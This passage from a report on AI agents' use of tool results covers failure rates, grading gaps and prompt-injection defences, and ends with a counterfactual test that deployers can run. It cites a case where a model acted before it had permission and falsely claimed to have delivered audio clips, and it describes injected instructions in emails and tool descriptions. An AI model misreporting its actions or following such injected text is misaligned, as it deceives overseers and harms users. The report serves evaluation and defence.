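| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% |

Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4-Mini had almost the same overall score, but GPT-5.4-Mini ignored results about eight times as often. Skipping the tool was the most common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. On 250 further questions that needed no tool, Llama-3.1-8B called one 98% of the time, so frequent tool calls aren't evidence of careful tool use.

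The low rates of ignored results are consistent with the gene experiments, where agents often kept a familiar answer. Most of the tasks behind those rates only require the model to copy a returned value into its answer, which is the least demanding way to use an observation. Prior knowledge still seems to matter. Leaving out the two Llama models, Soni found that the typical model ignored 12.24% of results in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests the finance rate is higher because models have plausible figures of their own for share prices and company values. Both percentages may be too high, because the simple text rule used to calculate them can count a faithful paraphrase as an ignored result.

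Each failure calls for a different check. A log of tool calls shows whether the agent skipped a tool. Comparing the answer with the tool's result shows whether the agent ignored that result, and tracing every figure in the answer to its source can reveal invented data.

Training may not penalise a false report. *EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a training task written by an AI agent. The model had to deliver audio clips by an authorised route and report the delivery status accurately. In two recorded attempts, it tried to deliver the clips before it had permission, and the tool rejected the call. The model apologised for the error in one attempt, but in the other it claimed to have delivered the clips. It later obtained permission and completed the delivery in both attempts, and both earned full reward because the grader checked only the final state.

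The correct outcome hid what had happened along the way, as with silent recovery from a false tool result. The rewards probably made the model neither more nor less honest, because every recorded attempt earned full reward and so none had an advantage over the others. The danger is greater when some attempts fail, because training then makes everything in a successful attempt more likely, including any false claims.

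A better grader would compare the model's statements with the tool results it had received by then. Having a language model read the whole run may not be enough, since model judges in the gene experiments rewarded agents that had ignored the evidence.

### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

Sometimes an agent shouldn't let an observation change its plan. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions for the agent in text it will read, such as a web page or email. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends a defence called **plan-then-execute**, in which the agent writes its whole plan before it reads any untrusted text and can't change the plan afterwards.

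Suppose a user asks an agent to read today's emails and send a summary to a colleague, and the agent follows a fixed plan with those two steps. If one email contains an instruction to forward the user's passwords to a stranger, the agent can't add that step, but false information from the email could still end up in the summary. The agent also can't change the recipient if it reads in another email that the colleague has left the company.

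The earlier results for ReWOO and the simulated body suggest that the drawbacks of such a design depend on how predictable the task is. *Learning to Inject* (2026) agrees that fixed plans prevent injected text from choosing an agent's actions, but argues that they sacrifice the flexibility that makes agents useful. In the paper's attack tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, which suggests that asking for confirmation before sensitive steps could be another defence.

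A fixed plan is also only as trustworthy as the text the agent reads before planning, which includes the descriptions of its tools. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, added malicious instructions to about 40% of the tool descriptions in a benchmark. These instructions could lead the agent to misuse a different, harmless tool, even if it never called the tool whose description had been altered. Five existing defences left the attack success rate relatively high.

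Shi and colleagues' own defence checks each proposed tool call against the user's request. If a call looks suspicious, the software moves that tool to a separate list, and the agent plans from each list without seeing the other. This defence reduced successful attacks to a negligible level and preserved performance on ordinary tasks, but it used about 1.5 times as many tokens as an agent with no defence.

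Another approach keeps the agent flexible but tracks where its information came from. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) compares this approach with an agent that needs human approval for every consequential tool call. The agent with information tracking needs approval only for calls that break a security policy, such as a call that relies on untrusted text. It completed as many tasks while asking for 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer approvals. No attack succeeded in these tests, partly because the researchers assumed that the human reviewer would catch every malicious call. A real reviewer may miss some, though having fewer requests to read should help.

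*Twin Agent* (2026) divides the work between two agents. One reads untrusted tool results and writes short hints, and the other uses those hints to decide what to do, so it can adapt to what the first one finds. A detector blocks any hint that seems to contain an injected instruction. The paper calls this design secure, but it is secure only if attackers can't write a short instruction that gets past the detector and still works.

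These defences can also keep people from correcting an agent. If the scaffold treats all text that arrives during a run as untrusted, it may block a genuine stop order along with the attacks. Stop orders therefore need their own channel, which web pages and tool results can't write to.

### A test that a deployer can run

A company that uses an agent can measure how much it depends on a particular observation. Suppose the agent handles refunds, and each decision should depend on whether the order record lists a parcel as delivered. The test has five steps:

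1. Choose a set of cases in which the record should decide the outcome.
2. Run the agent once on each case, and save its history and environment just before it sees the record.
3. Continue from the saved point again with nothing changed.
4. Continue from the same point with the delivery status reversed, in every place where the agent could look it up.
5. Compare both new decisions with the original one.

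All of this should happen in a copy of the system that can't send messages or money to anyone.

Imagine that the unchanged reruns give the original decision 96% of the time, and the runs with a reversed record keep it 30% of the time. If the agent ignored the record, it would also have kept its decision in about 96% of the altered runs. The change therefore accounts for

96 − 30 = 66 percentage points.

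The agent changed its original decision in 70% of the altered runs, but it would have done so in about 4% of runs anyway. Without the unchanged reruns, the effect would appear to be the full 70 points.

The result doesn't show whether, in the other 30% of runs, the agent overlooked the record or distrusted it. The company should also count how many of the altered runs reached the decision that the new record supports, because an agent can change its decision and still be wrong. More runs with a harmless edit, such as rewording the record, would serve as a control, as in the gene experiments.

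The same method can test how an agent responds to warnings and stop orders, if the company defines the right response in advance. For example, if the observation is altered to show that permission was refused, an agent that works around the refusal should fail the test, even though it changed its behaviour.

To make the comparison possible, the company has to log:

- the model version, sampling settings, prompts and tool descriptions
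- the full history and a snapshot of the environment at the saved point
- both versions of the observation, as the tool returned them and as the model received them, because the scaffold may shorten a result
- every later tool call, with its inputs and result
- the final state of the environment and the agent's message to the user, so that someone can check one against the other

Complete records also help when something goes wrong outside a test. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for security incidents and found three. It later found a fourth in a set of stored transcripts that the first search had missed.

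The number of cases determines how precise the estimate is. With n separate cases, and treating the two reruns of each case as independent, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √((0.96 × 0.04 + 0.30 × 0.70) / n).

| Separate cases | Margin of error around 66 points |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±20 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 400 | ±5 points |

About 100 pairs of reruns are therefore enough for a useful first estimate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two versions of an agent, the company would need about 390 pairs for each version.

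The cases must differ, because repeated runs on the same case tend to give the same result. If 100 pairs came from only ten cases and the correlation within each case were 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 18 independent pairs, and the margin of error would be ±23 points.

Tests of stop orders need the largest samples, since even rare failures can be serious. If an agent obeys all 100 stop orders in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.
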